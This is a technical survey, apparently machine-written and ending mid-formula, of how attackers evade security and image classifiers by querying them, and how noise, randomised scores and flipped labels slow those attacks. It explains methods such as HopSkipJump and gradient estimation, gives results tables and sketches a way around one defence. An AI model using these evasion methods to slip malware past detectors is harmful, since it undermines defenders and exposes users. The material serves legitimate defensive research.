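# How noisy, random or delayed classifier feedback affects attackers who learn by querying

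## How attackers learn from a classifier's answers

A security classifier is a program that sorts incoming items into malicious and benign. Antivirus products use classifiers on files, mail providers on messages, intrusion detectors on network traffic, and social networks on accounts and uploaded pictures. Many classifiers use machine learning, in which a model is trained on labelled examples of both kinds and then classifies new items. An attacker who wants to get a malicious item past the model can find its weak spots without seeing inside it, by submitting an item, observing the result, changing the item and submitting it again. Some defenders interfere with this feedback by adding noise to the answers, randomising the model, returning misleading confidence values or answering late. How much this hinders an attacker depends on how the attacker uses the answers.

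### What the attacker can see

In *Adversarial EXEmples*, Demetrio, Coull and colleagues (2020) describe the usual pipeline for detecting Windows malware. The detector turns a program z into a list of numerical features, x = φ(z). A prediction function f maps these features to a score f(x), the estimated probability that the program is malware. If f(x) reaches a threshold θ, the detector labels the program malicious; otherwise, it labels it legitimate. A filter for spam or hostile traffic can work the same way with different features.

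An attacker with white-box access knows φ, f and θ and can compute which change lowers the score fastest. With black-box access, the attacker can only submit inputs (queries) and observe the responses (feedback). *'Security Theater'* (Sethi, Kantardzic and Ryu, 2018) describes a black-box attacker who knows roughly which features the system uses, from publications or educated guessing, but nothing about the type of model or its training data. This attacker wants the classifier to accept malicious items, and has an ordinary user's access and a limited number of queries before somebody notices. The classifier returns only accept or reject, but the attacker can still learn from this. *Data Driven Exploratory Attacks on Black Box Classifiers in Adversarial Domains* (Sethi and Kantardzic, 2017) gives the example of two spam emails that differ in one word. If the filter stops only the email with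 that word, the attacker can infer that the word affects the filter's decision.

Criminals do test malware this way. *AVCheck website used as an anti-malware detection tool deactivated*, from Spain's national cybersecurity institute INCIBE, describes a service that let malware developers check whether antivirus programs would detect a file before releasing it. The Record reported that Dutch police called AVCheck one of the largest such services used internationally. Police have since seized its website.

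Classifiers give attackers three main forms of feedback. Score-based attacks use the classifier's scores, the most informative form, while decision-based attacks use only the final label. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) also considers an intermediate form, in which a service returns scores for only the few most likely classes. For image classifiers, *Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) puts the strongest score-based attacks at dozens of queries and decision-based attacks at thousands.

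The third form is a visible consequence, such as a blocked upload or a suspended account. It carries about as much information as a label, but the attacker pays for it. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, write the attacker's bill as

cost = Q_total · c₀ + Q_flagged · c_flagged,

where Q_total counts all queries, Q_flagged counts those the classifier labels as bad, c₀ is the small cost of any query and c_flagged is the much larger extra cost of getting caught. They ran existing decision-based attacks on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, treating the class to be evaded as the "bad" one. Half or more of the queries came back flagged. One widely used attack, HopSkipJump, needed a median of 1,752 queries, 953 of them flagged.

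In *Rewriting the Budget*, Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025) calculate how soon flagged queries would get an attacker suspended from the social network X. X allows an account 2,400 posts a day but suspends it after roughly 5 to 10 violations. With a limit of 10 and half the queries flagged, the attacker loses the account after about 20 posts. At the same limit, HopSkipJump's 953 flagged queries would use up about 95 accounts. Attackers can reduce the number of flagged queries by making more harmless ones, but *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) argues that the few hundred flagged queries that remain are still plenty to alert a defender.

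### Four ways to learn without noise

The attacker wants to lower some quantity f. For a malware detector, f can be the malware score. For an image classifier, f is usually the margin between the score of the true class and that of the highest-scoring other class, and the attack succeeds once f drops below zero.

The first method estimates a gradient, the direction in which f changes fastest. In the form that Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, use, the attacker draws a random direction u, moves the input x a small distance μ along it and computes

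g = [f(x + μu) − f(x)] u / μ.

The attacker then replaces x with x − ηg, where η is a step size, and moves the result back toward the original if it is too far away. Suppose the score is 0.90 and a nudge of μ = 0.1 along u lowers it to 0.88. Dividing the change of −0.02 by μ gives g = −0.2u, so subtracting ηg moves the input further along u. If the score had risen to 0.92 instead, the same rule would have moved the input in the opposite direction.

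One random direction reveals little about an input with thousands of dimensions, so attackers average the estimate over m directions. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) gives a version of this method that takes m + 1 queries per step. The estimate depends on small differences between two answers, which noise can easily hide.

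Random search uses only the sign of the difference, not its size. The attacker tries x + μu and keeps the change if f falls. Otherwise, the attacker discards it and draws another u. Each try takes one query because the current score is already known. Dashtbani and colleagues count Square Attack, which changes square patches of an image in this way, among the attacks that need only dozens of queries.

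Without scores there is no difference to measure, except at the decision boundary, where a tiny change flips the label. HopSkipJump, which Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019) introduced in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, walks along that boundary. The attacker begins with an input that already gets the wanted label, however little it resembles the original, and repeats three steps:

1. Search by repeated halving on the line between the current input and the original, until the input sits just on the wanted side of the boundary.
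2. Send B slightly displaced copies of that input. Count each displacement as +1 if the copy keeps the wanted label and −1 if it does not, and average: (1/B) Σ φ(x + δu_b) u_b, where φ is the +1 or −1, u_b a random direction and δ the size of the displacement. The average points roughly at right angles to the boundary, into the wanted region.
3. Move in that direction, halving the step until the label is the wanted one, and go back to step 1.

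HopSkipJump estimates which direction to move in using B queries per round, where B starts at 100 and grows with the square root of the number of rounds. Each round moves the altered input closer to the original while keeping it misclassified. On ImageNet, the median distance was 9.75 after 1,000 queries, 2.30 after 5,000 and 0.84 after 20,000. The older Boundary Attack discards failed tries, which HopSkipJump uses, and its median distance was still 31.95 after 5,000 queries.

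These methods all start afresh with each new input. The fourth approach stores what the attacker has learned in a surrogate model, and once that model is good enough, the attacker no longer needs the target's answers. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) had the target label inputs they had generated, trained a surrogate on those labels, and used their full knowledge of the surrogate to craft adversarial inputs offline. The target, an image classifier hosted by MetaMind, misclassified 84.24% of those adversarial inputs.

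*REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and reward, to train a policy, which is a learned rule for what to do next. At each step the policy either changes the sample or submits it. It earns a large reward for evasion and loses a point for every change and every detection, so it learns to query sparingly. The policy was trained against a stand-in detector built from separate data, then tested on the real targets, seven kinds of Android malware detector that returned only labels. It got 78.8% of samples through within 20 queries each, using 7.4 on average. When the stand-in and target shared a design and a feature set, the success rate was 96.6% and the average was 3.6 queries. A defence that distorts the target's answers can affect only those few queries, because the policy did most of its learning on the stand-in.

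### Slower is not the same as prevented

Papers measure an attack's progress in several ways that are easy to confuse. One measure, convergence, comes from optimisation. An attack has converged when no small change improves its result, which for a score-based attack means that the gradient of f is close to zero. Qin and colleagues give an upper bound on the number of queries this takes. Without noise, the bound grows as d³/(εδ²), where d is the number of input dimensions, ε the tolerated error from smoothing f, and δ the target for the average squared gradient. Halving δ therefore quadruples the bound. Real attacks can need far fewer queries than the bound, so a defence that raises it may not slow any particular attack.

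Convergence also differs from evasion. A score-based attack can settle at a point that the classifier still flags, and it can evade the classifier long before it settles. HopSkipJump's inputs evade from the start, so convergence there concerns how close they can get to the original input. Chen and colleagues prove convergence for an idealised version of the attack that knows the true gradient.

A defender cares about the attack success rate, the share of attempted inputs that evade the classifier within the query budget. The budget is the largest number of queries the attacker is able or allowed to make, and a success rate means little without it. McFadden and colleagues set it at 20, Chen and colleagues at 25,000, and Ilyas and colleagues at a million for their score-based attack. For images, there is also a limit on how much the input may change.

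The experiments of Ilyas and colleagues show what the budget does to a conclusion. They tried to make an ImageNet classifier assign a chosen wrong class:

| What the attacker sees | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| All scores | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| Top class and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| Top label only | 90% | 2.7 million |

Hiding the scores raised the median number of queries more than 230-fold, from 11,550 to 2.7 million, but nine attacks in ten still succeeded. Chen and colleagues mention that Google's image service accepted 1,800 requests a minute at the time. At that rate, 11,550 queries take about six and a half minutes and 2.7 million take 25 hours, which would hardly stop a determined attacker. Under a hard cap of 10,000 queries, however, more than half of the score-based attacks would have failed even without a defence. So a drop in the success rate to 10% at 10,000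 queries may mean that the attack has become impossible or only that it needs more queries. A test with a larger budget is needed to tell which, unless something outside the classifier, such as a ban, enforces the cap.

### Where the answers can go wrong

Feedback passes through several stages on its way to the attacker, and a defender can interfere at any of them.

- The input, before classification. Qin and colleagues add random noise to every query, so the model judges a slightly different input from the one the attacker sent.
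- The model. A defender can randomise its weights or the intermediate values it computes, or draw each answer from a different classifier.
- The returned score. Dashtbani and colleagues multiply the model's raw outputs by a random factor before turning them into probabilities. Javeri and colleagues alter the probabilities by a deterministic rule.
- The returned label. The system gives the wrong verdict on some share of queries, which ordinary users feel directly.
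- The time of the answer. The verdict or the ban is correct but arrives late. Delay leaves the values alone and limits how many rounds of questions the attacker can fit in.

*A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) similarly distinguishes perturbing inputs from perturbing outputs in defences against copying a model. The stage matters because noise affects only what is computed after it. Noise in the input or the weights can change the score and, near the threshold, the label. Changes to the score alone can leave every label intact, in which case they don't hinder a decision-based attacker, as Dashtbani and colleagues say of their own method. Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause (2021) point out in *PopSkipJump* that answers can also vary unintentionally, because of measurement errors, a noisy channel or a changing set of classifiers.

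### Random and systematic error

For scores, the distortion has two parts. The answer to a query x is f(x) + b(x) + e, where f(x) is the undistorted score, b(x) is a systematic error that is the same whenever the attacker sends x, and e is a random error with mean zero, drawn afresh each time. If the attacker sends x n times and averages the answers, the typical size of the random error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so a hundred repeats cut it to a tenth. Averaging does not change the systematic error. Labels behave in much the same way. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues note that repeated queries to a classifier with random answers reveal the underlying probabilities to any precision, so a randomised label can end up giving the attacker a kind of score.

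Systematic error hinders an attacker only if it varies with the input. A detector that adds 0.02 to every score leaves the differences between scores unchanged, and the attacks above rely on those differences. To mislead the attacker in the earlier example, the defender would have to return 0.92 for the nudged input instead of the true 0.88. The attacker would then abandon a good direction, and repeating the query would return 0.92 again. Javeri and colleagues use this idea in their defence, choosing the returned probabilities so that the gradient an attacker would infer points as far as possible from the true one, while keeping the top label the same and the total change in the scores within a limit.

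The two kinds of error do not correspond exactly to random and deterministic defences. If the defender adds fresh noise to the input each time, averaging the answers gives a smoothed version of f. Qin and colleagues bound the gap between f and this smoothed version by νL√d, where ν is the size of the noise and L limits how steeply f can change. Averaging therefore leaves some systematic error, but this misleads the attacker only where the smoothed score slopes differently from the real one. Fixed noise, which the defender derives from the input or from a constant seed, is random in origin, but repeating the same query does not remove it. The attacker can still average over slightly different inputs if the noise changes from one to the next.

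Systematic error also has a weakness, because an attacker can work out an error that is consistent. Dashtbani and colleagues describe a defence that reverses the slope of the score, so that changes that help the attacker appear to hurt. An attacker who knows this moves in the opposite direction to the one the score suggests.

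## Noise in scores: attacks that estimate a gradient or search at random

Score-based attacks depend on small differences between the scores a classifier returns, and noise too small for ordinary users to notice can hide those differences. The experiments that measured this effect used image classifiers, mostly on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour pictures in ten classes.

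### How noise hides a difference

Suppose a change to the input lowers the score by 0.001, and the defender adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each answer. The attacker subtracts one noisy answer from the other, so the difference contains both errors. Its noise has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.01, or about 0.014, which is fourteen times the change the attacker is trying to measure. If the noise is normally distributed, the measured difference has the wrong sign with probability Φ(−0.001/0.014), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is about 47%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

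A bigger step makes the wrong sign less likely. If the attacker moves ten times as far and the score changes in proportion, the true difference is 0.01, the noise stays the same, and the attacker gets the wrong sign about 24% of the time. But over longer distances the score stops changing in proportion, so the difference becomes a poorer estimate of the slope at the starting point.

An attacker who estimates a gradient divides the difference by the step size μ, which also divides the noise by μ. At μ = 0.001, an error of 0.014 in the difference becomes an error of 14 in the estimated slope. Such attackers have some protection because they average over many directions before they move. In Qin and colleagues' experiments, NES, the gradient-estimating attack of Ilyas and colleagues, used 30 differences per step on CIFAR-10 and 60 on ImageNet.

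Random search lacks that protection, and a single noisy score can also stall it. To save queries, the attacker stores the best score so far and compares each new score with it. Eventually the attacker stores a score that is too low by chance. Suppose it is 0.02 too low, which is two standard deviations of the noise. A change that lowers the true score by 0.001 is then accepted only if its own noise is below −0.019, which happens about 3% of the time. A change that raises the true score by 0.001 is accepted about 2% of the time. The attacker can avoid this by measuring the current input again before each comparison, but that doubles the number of queries per try.

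*On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* (Byun, Go and Kim, 2021) reports this kind of stall. The SimBA attack tries fixed directions one at a time and keeps those that lower the score. It moved ImageNet pictures an average distance of 4.02 without input noise and 0.57 with input noise of 0.01.

The noise and the change in the example are plausible, and real values can be worse for the attacker. Byun and colleagues found that noise of 0.01 on the pixels, whose values run from 0 to 1, made the margin of CIFAR-10 images vary with a standard deviation of 0.04. Aithal and Li (2021), in *Mitigating Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Output Noise Perturbation*, measured how much an attacker's small step changes the score of a class other than the top one. The average change was 0.0002 on CIFAR-10 and 0.00000005 on ImageNet, where they used a smaller step.

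### Random Noise Defense

The defence of Qin and colleagues, Random Noise Defense, takes one line of code. For each query x, the model classifies x + νv instead, where v is fresh standard normal noise and ν sets its size. The attacker who wants f(x + μu) − f(x) therefore gets

f(x + μu + νv₁) − f(x + νv₂),

which splits into two parts:

[f(x + μu + νv₁) − f(x + νv₁)] + [f(x + νv₁) − f(x + νv₂)].

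The first bracket accurately measures the change in f along u, but at a slightly displaced point. The second does not depend on u. If f changes at a rate of at most L, the second bracket is at most Lν‖v₁ − v₂‖. Dividing by μ leaves an error whose size depends on the ratio α = ν/μ, so the defender wants noise that is large compared with the attacker's step.

Qin and colleagues turn this into a convergence theorem for attacks that estimate a gradient. After Q steps, the average squared gradient is at most

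C · γ(α) / √(Q + 1), with γ(α) = α + √2/2,

where C collects the number of dimensions d, the limit L, the size of the allowed change and the tolerated smoothing error ε. The bound on the number of queries therefore grows with γ(α)². Relative to the bound without noise, the growth is γ(α)²/γ(0)², which simplifies to (1 + √2α)². For a defender who uses ν = 0.02:

- against μ = 0.001, α is 20 and the bound grows about 860-fold;
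- against μ = 0.01, α is 2 and the bound grows about 15-fold.

For random search, they show that the chance that noise reverses the sign of a comparison is at most 2Lν√d/|h|, where h is the true difference.

Adding noise lowers the model's clean accuracy, which limits how much the defender can use. The attacker's step size μ is also limited, because a larger step makes the gradient estimate less accurate even against an undefended model. When Qin and colleagues raised μ from 0.01 to 0.05 on ImageNet without a defense, the failure rate of NES rose from 5.1% to 22.8%, and that of Bandit, an attack that reuses earlier gradient estimates as a starting guess, rose from 5.0% to 25.7%.

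### What the bounds do and don't establish

These are upper bounds, so an 860-fold rise doesn't force any real attack to slow down. Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021) give the proof in *Supplementary Materials of Random Noise Defense against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, where they call the query count a "lower bound". But they derive it from an upper bound on the error, so that many queries are enough and fewer may be too.

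The bound for random search is weaker still. The true difference |h| cannot exceed Lμ‖u‖, and a normally distributed direction u has a length of about √d, so the bound is always at least about 2ν/μ. Once the noise ν is more than half the attacker's step μ, the theorem's upper bound on the probability exceeds 1 and so guarantees nothing. Qin and colleagues recommend the defence in exactly these settings.

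A more useful figure comes from Nguyen, Lao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks*, who treat the score as a straight line over these short distances. They show that the chance of a wrong decision rises with an arctangent of the noise-to-step ratio. For noise on the input, the same calculation gives the chance itself:

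P(wrong sign) = (1/π) · arctan(√2 ν/μ).

This is 30% when the noise equals the step, 39% when it is twice the step and 49% when it is twenty times the step. It can approach 50% but never exceed it. An attacker who is wrong 39% of the time is still right more often than not, so at ν = 2μ the search should only be slower, provided the attacker measures both inputs afresh, which avoids the stall described above.

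Derivative-free optimisation, the study of how to minimise a function from its values alone, gives lower bounds on the number of queries an attacker needs. *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization* (Jamieson, Nowak and Recht, 2012) covers strongly convex functions, which curve upward everywhere by at least a fixed amount. It proves that when every value carries independent noise of variance σ², any method will have an expected error of at least a constant times √(dσ²/T) on some function in this class, where d is the dimension and T is the number of queries. Doubling σ therefore quadruples the number of queries needed to guarantee a given error, whatever algorithm the attacker picks. *On the Complexity of Bandit and Derivative-Free Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Shamir, 2013) proves a stronger dependence on dimension, with the required number of queries growing at least with d²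 for smooth, strongly convex functions. For quadratic functions, the error can fall faster with the number of queries, as 1/T instead of 1/√T.

Both results assume that every answer carries its own noise. *Optimal Rates for Zero-Order Convex Optimization* (Duchi, Jordan and colleagues, 2015) studies pairs of values that share the same random draw. Most of the noise cancels when one value is subtracted from the other, and the convergence rate is only about a factor of √d worse than that of a method with access to gradients. A defender who draws one noise vector and reuses it gives the attacker such pairs.

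These floors apply only partly to classifiers. A classifier's score is not convex. The floors still hold in the worst case, because the wider class of functions includes the convex ones, but no theorem shows that a given malware detector or image model is near that worst case. The floors also apply to convergence, and an attacker can evade a classifier without converging. Finally, they assume an attacker who starts with no idea of the right direction, whereas Subspace Attack takes candidate directions from the gradients of other models. When Byun and colleagues tested it against input noise of 0.01, it still succeeded on 61.2% of ImageNet pictures.

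So the theory supports a qualitative claim, that more noise relative to the step makes the attack harder, and leaves the amount to experiment.

### Failure rates and query counts

The appendix to Random Noise Defense lists results for attackers who did not average repeated answers. Each attack could make up to 10,000 queries and change each pixel by at most 0.05. The table gives failure rates without noise and with noise of ν = 0.02, for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 and Inception v3 on ImageNet. ZO-signSGD estimates a gradient and uses only its signs. SignHunter flips blocks of signs in the perturbation. For Square Attack, μ is the share of pixels changed at a time.

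| Attack | μ | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 0.001 | 0% → 48.4% | 11.7% → 76.2% |
| NES | 0.01 | 0% → 6% | 5% → 31.3% |
| ZO-signSGD | 0.001 | 0% → 49.3% | 11.4% → 82.5% |
| ZO-signSGD | 0.01 | 0% → 10% | 31.2% → 37.3% |
| Bandit | 0.001 | 0% → 69.6% | 40% → 68.4% |
| Bandit | 0.01 | 0% → 62.2% | 5% → 60.4% |
| Square | 0.1 | 0% → 21.5% | 0.3% → 26.4% |
| Square | 0.5 | 0% → 10.5% | 8% → 15.4% |
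| SignHunter | – | 0% → 36.7% | 5.6% → 53.2% |

As predicted, in every pair of rows the attack with the larger step fails less often under noise. For NES on CIFAR-10, choosing μ = 0.01 instead of 0.001 removes most of the defence. For ZO-signSGD on ImageNet, the larger step accounts for most of the remaining failures, since the attack fails on 31.2% of pictures even without noise. Bandit hardly benefits from a larger step, perhaps because it carries a bad estimate into later iterations, but Qin and colleagues did not test this.

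Noise slowed the attacks far less than predicted. Without noise, successful NES attacks on CIFAR-10 took 280 queries on average at μ = 0.001. An 860-fold slowdown would have raised that to about 240,000, and almost no attacks would have finished within 10,000. With noise, about half did, in 1,448 queries on average. With ν and μ both at 0.01, the bound grows almost sixfold, but Qin and colleagues recorded no failures, and the average rose only from 267 queries to 399.

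The query counts cover only successful attacks, so a lower median does not necessarily mean a faster attack. At μ = 0.01 on ImageNet, Bandit's median fell from 142 queries without noise to 20 with it. The median fell because the attack with noise failed on 60% of the images and succeeded mostly on those that take very few queries.

Byun and colleagues call their version of the same idea Small Noise Defense, and recommend noise of 0.01 or less. They tested it on 250 ImageNet pictures, limiting attacks to 20,000 queries and the overall length of the change to 5. Success rates for three score-based attacks were as follows.

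| Attack | No noise | Noise 0.001 | Noise 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA | 74.4% | 50.4% | 10.0% |
| SimBA-DCT | 95.2% | 68.4% | 10.4% |
| Bandit | 98.4% | 8.4% | 16.4% |

SimBA-DCT is a version of SimBA that makes smooth, low-frequency changes. The effects are large for so little noise, but Qin and colleagues object that earlier work of this kind overestimated the effect of small noise because it did not let the attacker choose a larger step.

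In the last row, oddly, ten times as much noise made Bandit more successful. Part of the reason may be that noise sometimes pushes a picture over the threshold by accident, which counts as a success for the attack if the test counts any wrong answer. Nguyen and colleagues avoid this by counting an attack on a random classifier as successful only if the classifier's average output is wrong.

Bandit's success under noise also depends heavily on the attacker's settings. Dashtbani and colleagues ran it against the same kind of network as Byun and colleagues, a ResNet-50, with the same noise of 0.01 and the same limit on the change to each picture. It succeeded on 73.8% of pictures, against 16.4% in the test by Byun and colleagues, even though it had half the query budget. The most likely reason for the gap is that the two groups used different implementations of the attack. A success rate for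 Bandit under noise is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which implementation was used.

The loss of clean accuracy varies with the network. At ν = 0.02, Qin and colleagues report a drop from 96.6% to 93.6% for a WideResNet on CIFAR-10, and from 74.9% to 73.0% for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The WideResNet's error rate nearly doubles, from 3.4% to 6.4%. Byun and colleagues measured a drop from 91.3% to 87.6% on a smaller network, while Dashtbani and colleagues found a drop of half a point on VGG-16. At ν = 0.01, the losses in all these tests were about one point or less.

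A defender can add more noise while keeping the model accurate by first fine-tuning it on noisy images. After such fine-tuning, the WideResNet kept 92.4% accuracy at ν = 0.05 and the ResNet-50 kept 71.2%. In a harder test of the defence, where attackers could also average and tune their step, NES failed on 40.7% of CIFAR-10 images with the fine-tuned model alone and on 51.6% with the noise added. On ImageNet it failed on 3% and 42.1%, so nearly all the protection there came from the noise.

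### Noise on the returned scores

A defender who adds noise to the scores after classification can keep the top label fixed, so ordinary users still get the right verdict. Aithal and Li studied this for targeted attacks, where the attacker wants a particular wrong class t. The score F_t of that class starts close to zero, at about 0.001 on average for their CIFAR-10 model. NES uses the logarithm of F_t, and noise of size σ in F_t becomes noise of roughly σ/F_t in its logarithm. With σ = 0.01, the noise is about ten times the average starting score.

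They express this as a signal-to-noise ratio for each gradient estimate, which is at most 2L²β²/σ², where β is the attacker's step. They use it to predict that σ = 0.01 multiplies the number of queries by about 5,000 on CIFAR-10 and 9 million on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. I would not rely on those figures, because the derivation replaces log(1 + s) with s, which is accurate only when the noise is small compared with F_t, and here the noise is ten times larger than F_t. The growth factor also comes from a simplified function with assumed constants.

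The measured effect is still large. On ImageNet, with up to a million queries, the success rate of NES fell from 100% to 20% at σ = 0.0001 and to 2% at σ = 0.01. On CIFAR-10, the success rate of SimBA fell from 96.3% to 43.5% and 12.2% at the same noise levels. Park, Khan and colleagues (2021) likewise cut the success rate of ZOO, an attack that estimates the gradient pixel by pixel, to 0% in *Output Randomization*.

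Unless the defender holds the label fixed, the top class's lead limits how much noise the defender can add. Park and colleagues calculate the chance that noise lifts a rival class above the top one. For a lead of δ and independent normal noise with standard deviation σ on both scores, this chance is Φ(−δ/(√2σ)). Their printed formula divides by the variance instead of the standard deviation, and so allows too much noise. To keep the chance at 1%, a lead of 0.5 allows σ of about 0.15, while a lead of 0.02 allows only 0.006. The defender can therefore add the least noise to items near the threshold, where a security classifier's mistakes matter most.

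Output noise seems to be a much weaker defence when the attacker will accept any wrong class. Dashtbani and colleagues tested a later defence by Aithal and Li, which adds noise to the logits, the raw outputs that a model converts into probabilities. Square Attack still succeeded on 66.2% of CIFAR-10 images and 87.8% of ImageNet images. The attacker follows the margin between the two leading classes rather than a score near zero, so the difference the attacker has to measure is probably much larger.

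Some distortions of the output do not count as noise. Aithal and Li rounded the scores to 8, 4 and even 2 bits, and the attacks succeeded as often as before. They also tried an error proportional to the score, and the attack still succeeded on about 85% of images. This error multiplies every score by the same constant, which cancels when the attacker takes a ratio.

### Noise on hidden features

Nguyen and colleagues add noise inside the network, to the values that one layer passes to the next. Whether this defends better than adding noise to the input depends on how steeply the attacker's objective changes with those hidden values, relative to how steeply it changes with the input. When this ratio is higher, the same amount of noise hides more of the effect of the attacker's changes. The ratio tended to rise as they moved a picture toward misclassification, so the defence should get stronger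 as the attack advances.

Adding noise at a steep layer also reduces accuracy more, so the fair comparison is at equal accuracy loss. In the best case for feature noise, the network VGG19 on CIFAR-10 with a loss of about two points, 58.4% of images survived 10,000 queries of Square Attack, against 27.1% with input noise. For the other three networks on CIFAR-10, the two defences were within a few points of each other, and input noise was sometimes better. On ImageNet, feature noise led by about two to four points against Square Attack. Against NES, it trailed by one or two points on three of the four networks and led only on VGG19, by 28.4% to 11.5%.

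The theory only roughly explains which layer should receive the noise. In a vision transformer, which processes a picture as a sequence of patches, survival under Square Attack rose with the gradient at the noisy layer, from 48.3% to 77.3%. In VGG19, however, the layer with the second-largest gradient gave the worst result of the four tested. Dashtbani and colleagues also had to search for the right amount of noise separately for each network, and ended up with values from 0.35 to 3.0.

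### Random scaling of the logits

Random Logit Scaling, the defence of Dashtbani and colleagues, multiplies all the logits by one random number m, drawn afresh for each query from a uniform distribution between a and b. The ratio of any two class probabilities then becomes

p′ᵢ/p′ⱼ = (pᵢ/pⱼ)^m.

Since m is positive, the ranking of the classes and the clean accuracy never change, but the margin changes a great deal. If two classes have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the true margin is 0.2, but the attacker sees a margin of 0.10 when m = 0.5 and 0.97 when m = 10. Swings of that size hide a true change of 0.001.

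Dashtbani and colleagues compared the four places where noise can be added in one set-up, with 10,000 queries per attack and a pixel limit of 0.05. Each cell gives the result for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, then for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The last four columns are attack success rates.

| Noise on | Accuracy lost (points) | NES | Bandit | Square | SignHunter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 99.5% / 99.3% | 100% / 99.6% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
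| Input, ν = 0.02 | 3.4 / 2.1 | 88.4% / 83.8% | 54.9% / 53.3% | 79.0% / 75.5% | 60.3% / 52.2% |
| Hidden features | 0.6 / 0.2 | 84.9% / 79.6% | 57.5% / 67.5% | 70.9% / 77.5% | 45.1% / 58.0% |
| Logits, added | 0.4 / 2.2 | 87.4% / 78.4% | 51.1% / 82.3% | 66.2% / 87.8% | 43.1% / 76.5% |
| Logits, scaled by 0.5 to 1,000 | 0 / 0 | 73.0% / 56.9% | 1.6% / 27.5% | 43.1% / 48.5% | 17.9% / 21.4% |

Scaling does best in every column and does not reduce accuracy. When m ranges up to 1,000, fewer than one draw in a hundred falls below 10, so almost every answer shows near-certainty. Scaling's advantage therefore comes from giving the attacker little beyond the label, much as if the defender had withheld the scores.

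With this range of m, the success rate barely rose with the query budget, from 44.5% at both 1,000 and 5,000 queries to 46.2% at 10,000. Under input noise of 0.01, it rose from 76.1% to 86.4%. Dashtbani and colleagues interpret the flat curve as genuine robustness. It also fits the stall described earlier, in which one small m produces a deceptively low margin, the attacker stores it, and later answers rarely beat it. Averaging repeated answers reduces this stalling, so the flat curve reflects the particular attacker more than the defence.

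The scores became less reliable for users. Calibration error, the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, rose from 2.7% to 4.5% on CIFAR-10, about as much as with input noise of 0.02. The average distortion of the scores was small, at 0.027, compared with 0.087 for that input noise. Most CIFAR-10 images already score close to 1, where scaling up changes little, so the distortion is probably larger than average for uncertain items.

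The formula above also suggests a way round the defence without repeating queries. Taking logarithms gives log(p′ᵢ/p′ⱼ) = m · log(pᵢ/pⱼ), so with three or more classes the attacker can divide one log ratio by another from the same answer to cancel m. Extreme values of m may round the smaller probabilities to zero and spoil the calculation, but the attacker in the threat model of Dashtbani and colleagues avoids this problem by receiving the scaled logits. The adaptive attack they report against their own defence uses averaging instead. The method does not work on a detector with only two classes, malicious and benign, because a single ratio leaves nothing to cancel m.

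## Noise in decisions: attacks that see only the label

To interfere with a decision-based attack, the defender has to return some wrong labels, either by flipping labels directly or by randomising the input or the model. The experiments used image classifiers and, in older work, watermark detectors.

### How one wrong label derails a search

Each round of HopSkipJump begins with a binary search for the boundary. For example, the boundary might be at 0.7 on a line that runs from 0, the attacker's current input, which the detector accepts, to 1, the original input, which it flags. The attacker first queries the midpoint, 0.5. The correct answer, "benign", would narrow the search to between 0.5 and 1. If the detector returns "malicious" instead, the attacker searches between 0 and 0.5, where every correct answer is "benign", and closes in on 0.5. Later correct answers can't repair the mistake,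 because a binary search never returns to a half it has discarded.

The next step of the attack then fails too, because the displaced copies that HopSkipJump sends are all far from the boundary and get the same label. If the query at 0.75 instead wrongly returns "benign", the search ends near there, at an input that the detector flags, but HopSkipJump needs its current input to evade the detector.

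The attack runs a search in every round. If there are two possible labels and each answer has a 5% chance of being wrong, a ten-step search contains at least one error 40% of the time. If the chance is 10%, this rises to 65%.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues measured how noise affects these attacks on MNIST by replacing a share of the returned labels with random other ones. The table gives the median size of each attack's final change to the image, where smaller is better for the attacker. PopSkipJump is their own attack, built for classifiers with random answers.

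| Labels flipped | HopSkipJump | HopSkipJump, majority of three | PopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
| 5% | 0.022 | 0.007 | 0.006 |
| 10% | 0.036 | 0.013 | 0.006 |

HopSkipJump used about 13,000 queries at every flip rate, or about 40,000 when it repeated each query three times. PopSkipJump needed 14,270 queries when no labels were flipped, 17,856 when 5% were flipped, and 17,931 when 10% were flipped.

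The older Boundary Attack did much worse. Flipping 5% of labels made its median change 34 times as large, and taking a majority vote of three hardly helped. This attack takes thousands of small steps and keeps each one for which the returned label is still adversarial. A single wrongly accepted step can put it on the wrong side of the boundary, where it will reject almost everything it tries next. A majority vote of three is wrong 0.7% of the time, which could mean about 200 errors over the attack's 27,500 or so votes.

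### Searching with probabilities

PopSkipJump keeps the three-step outline of HopSkipJump but replaces the binary search. The attacker keeps a probability for every possible position of the boundary and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after each answer, instead of discarding half the line. Suppose 10% of labels are wrong and the boundary is equally likely to be in either half. A wrong answer at the midpoint lowers the probability of the correct half from 50% to 10%. One correct answer to the same query brings it back to 50%, and another raises it to 90%.

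In practice the attacker doesn't know how noisy the labels are, so the search estimates that as well. It assumes that the chance of getting the original's label at position x on the line is

p(x) = ε + (1 − 2ε) · σ(s(x − z)),

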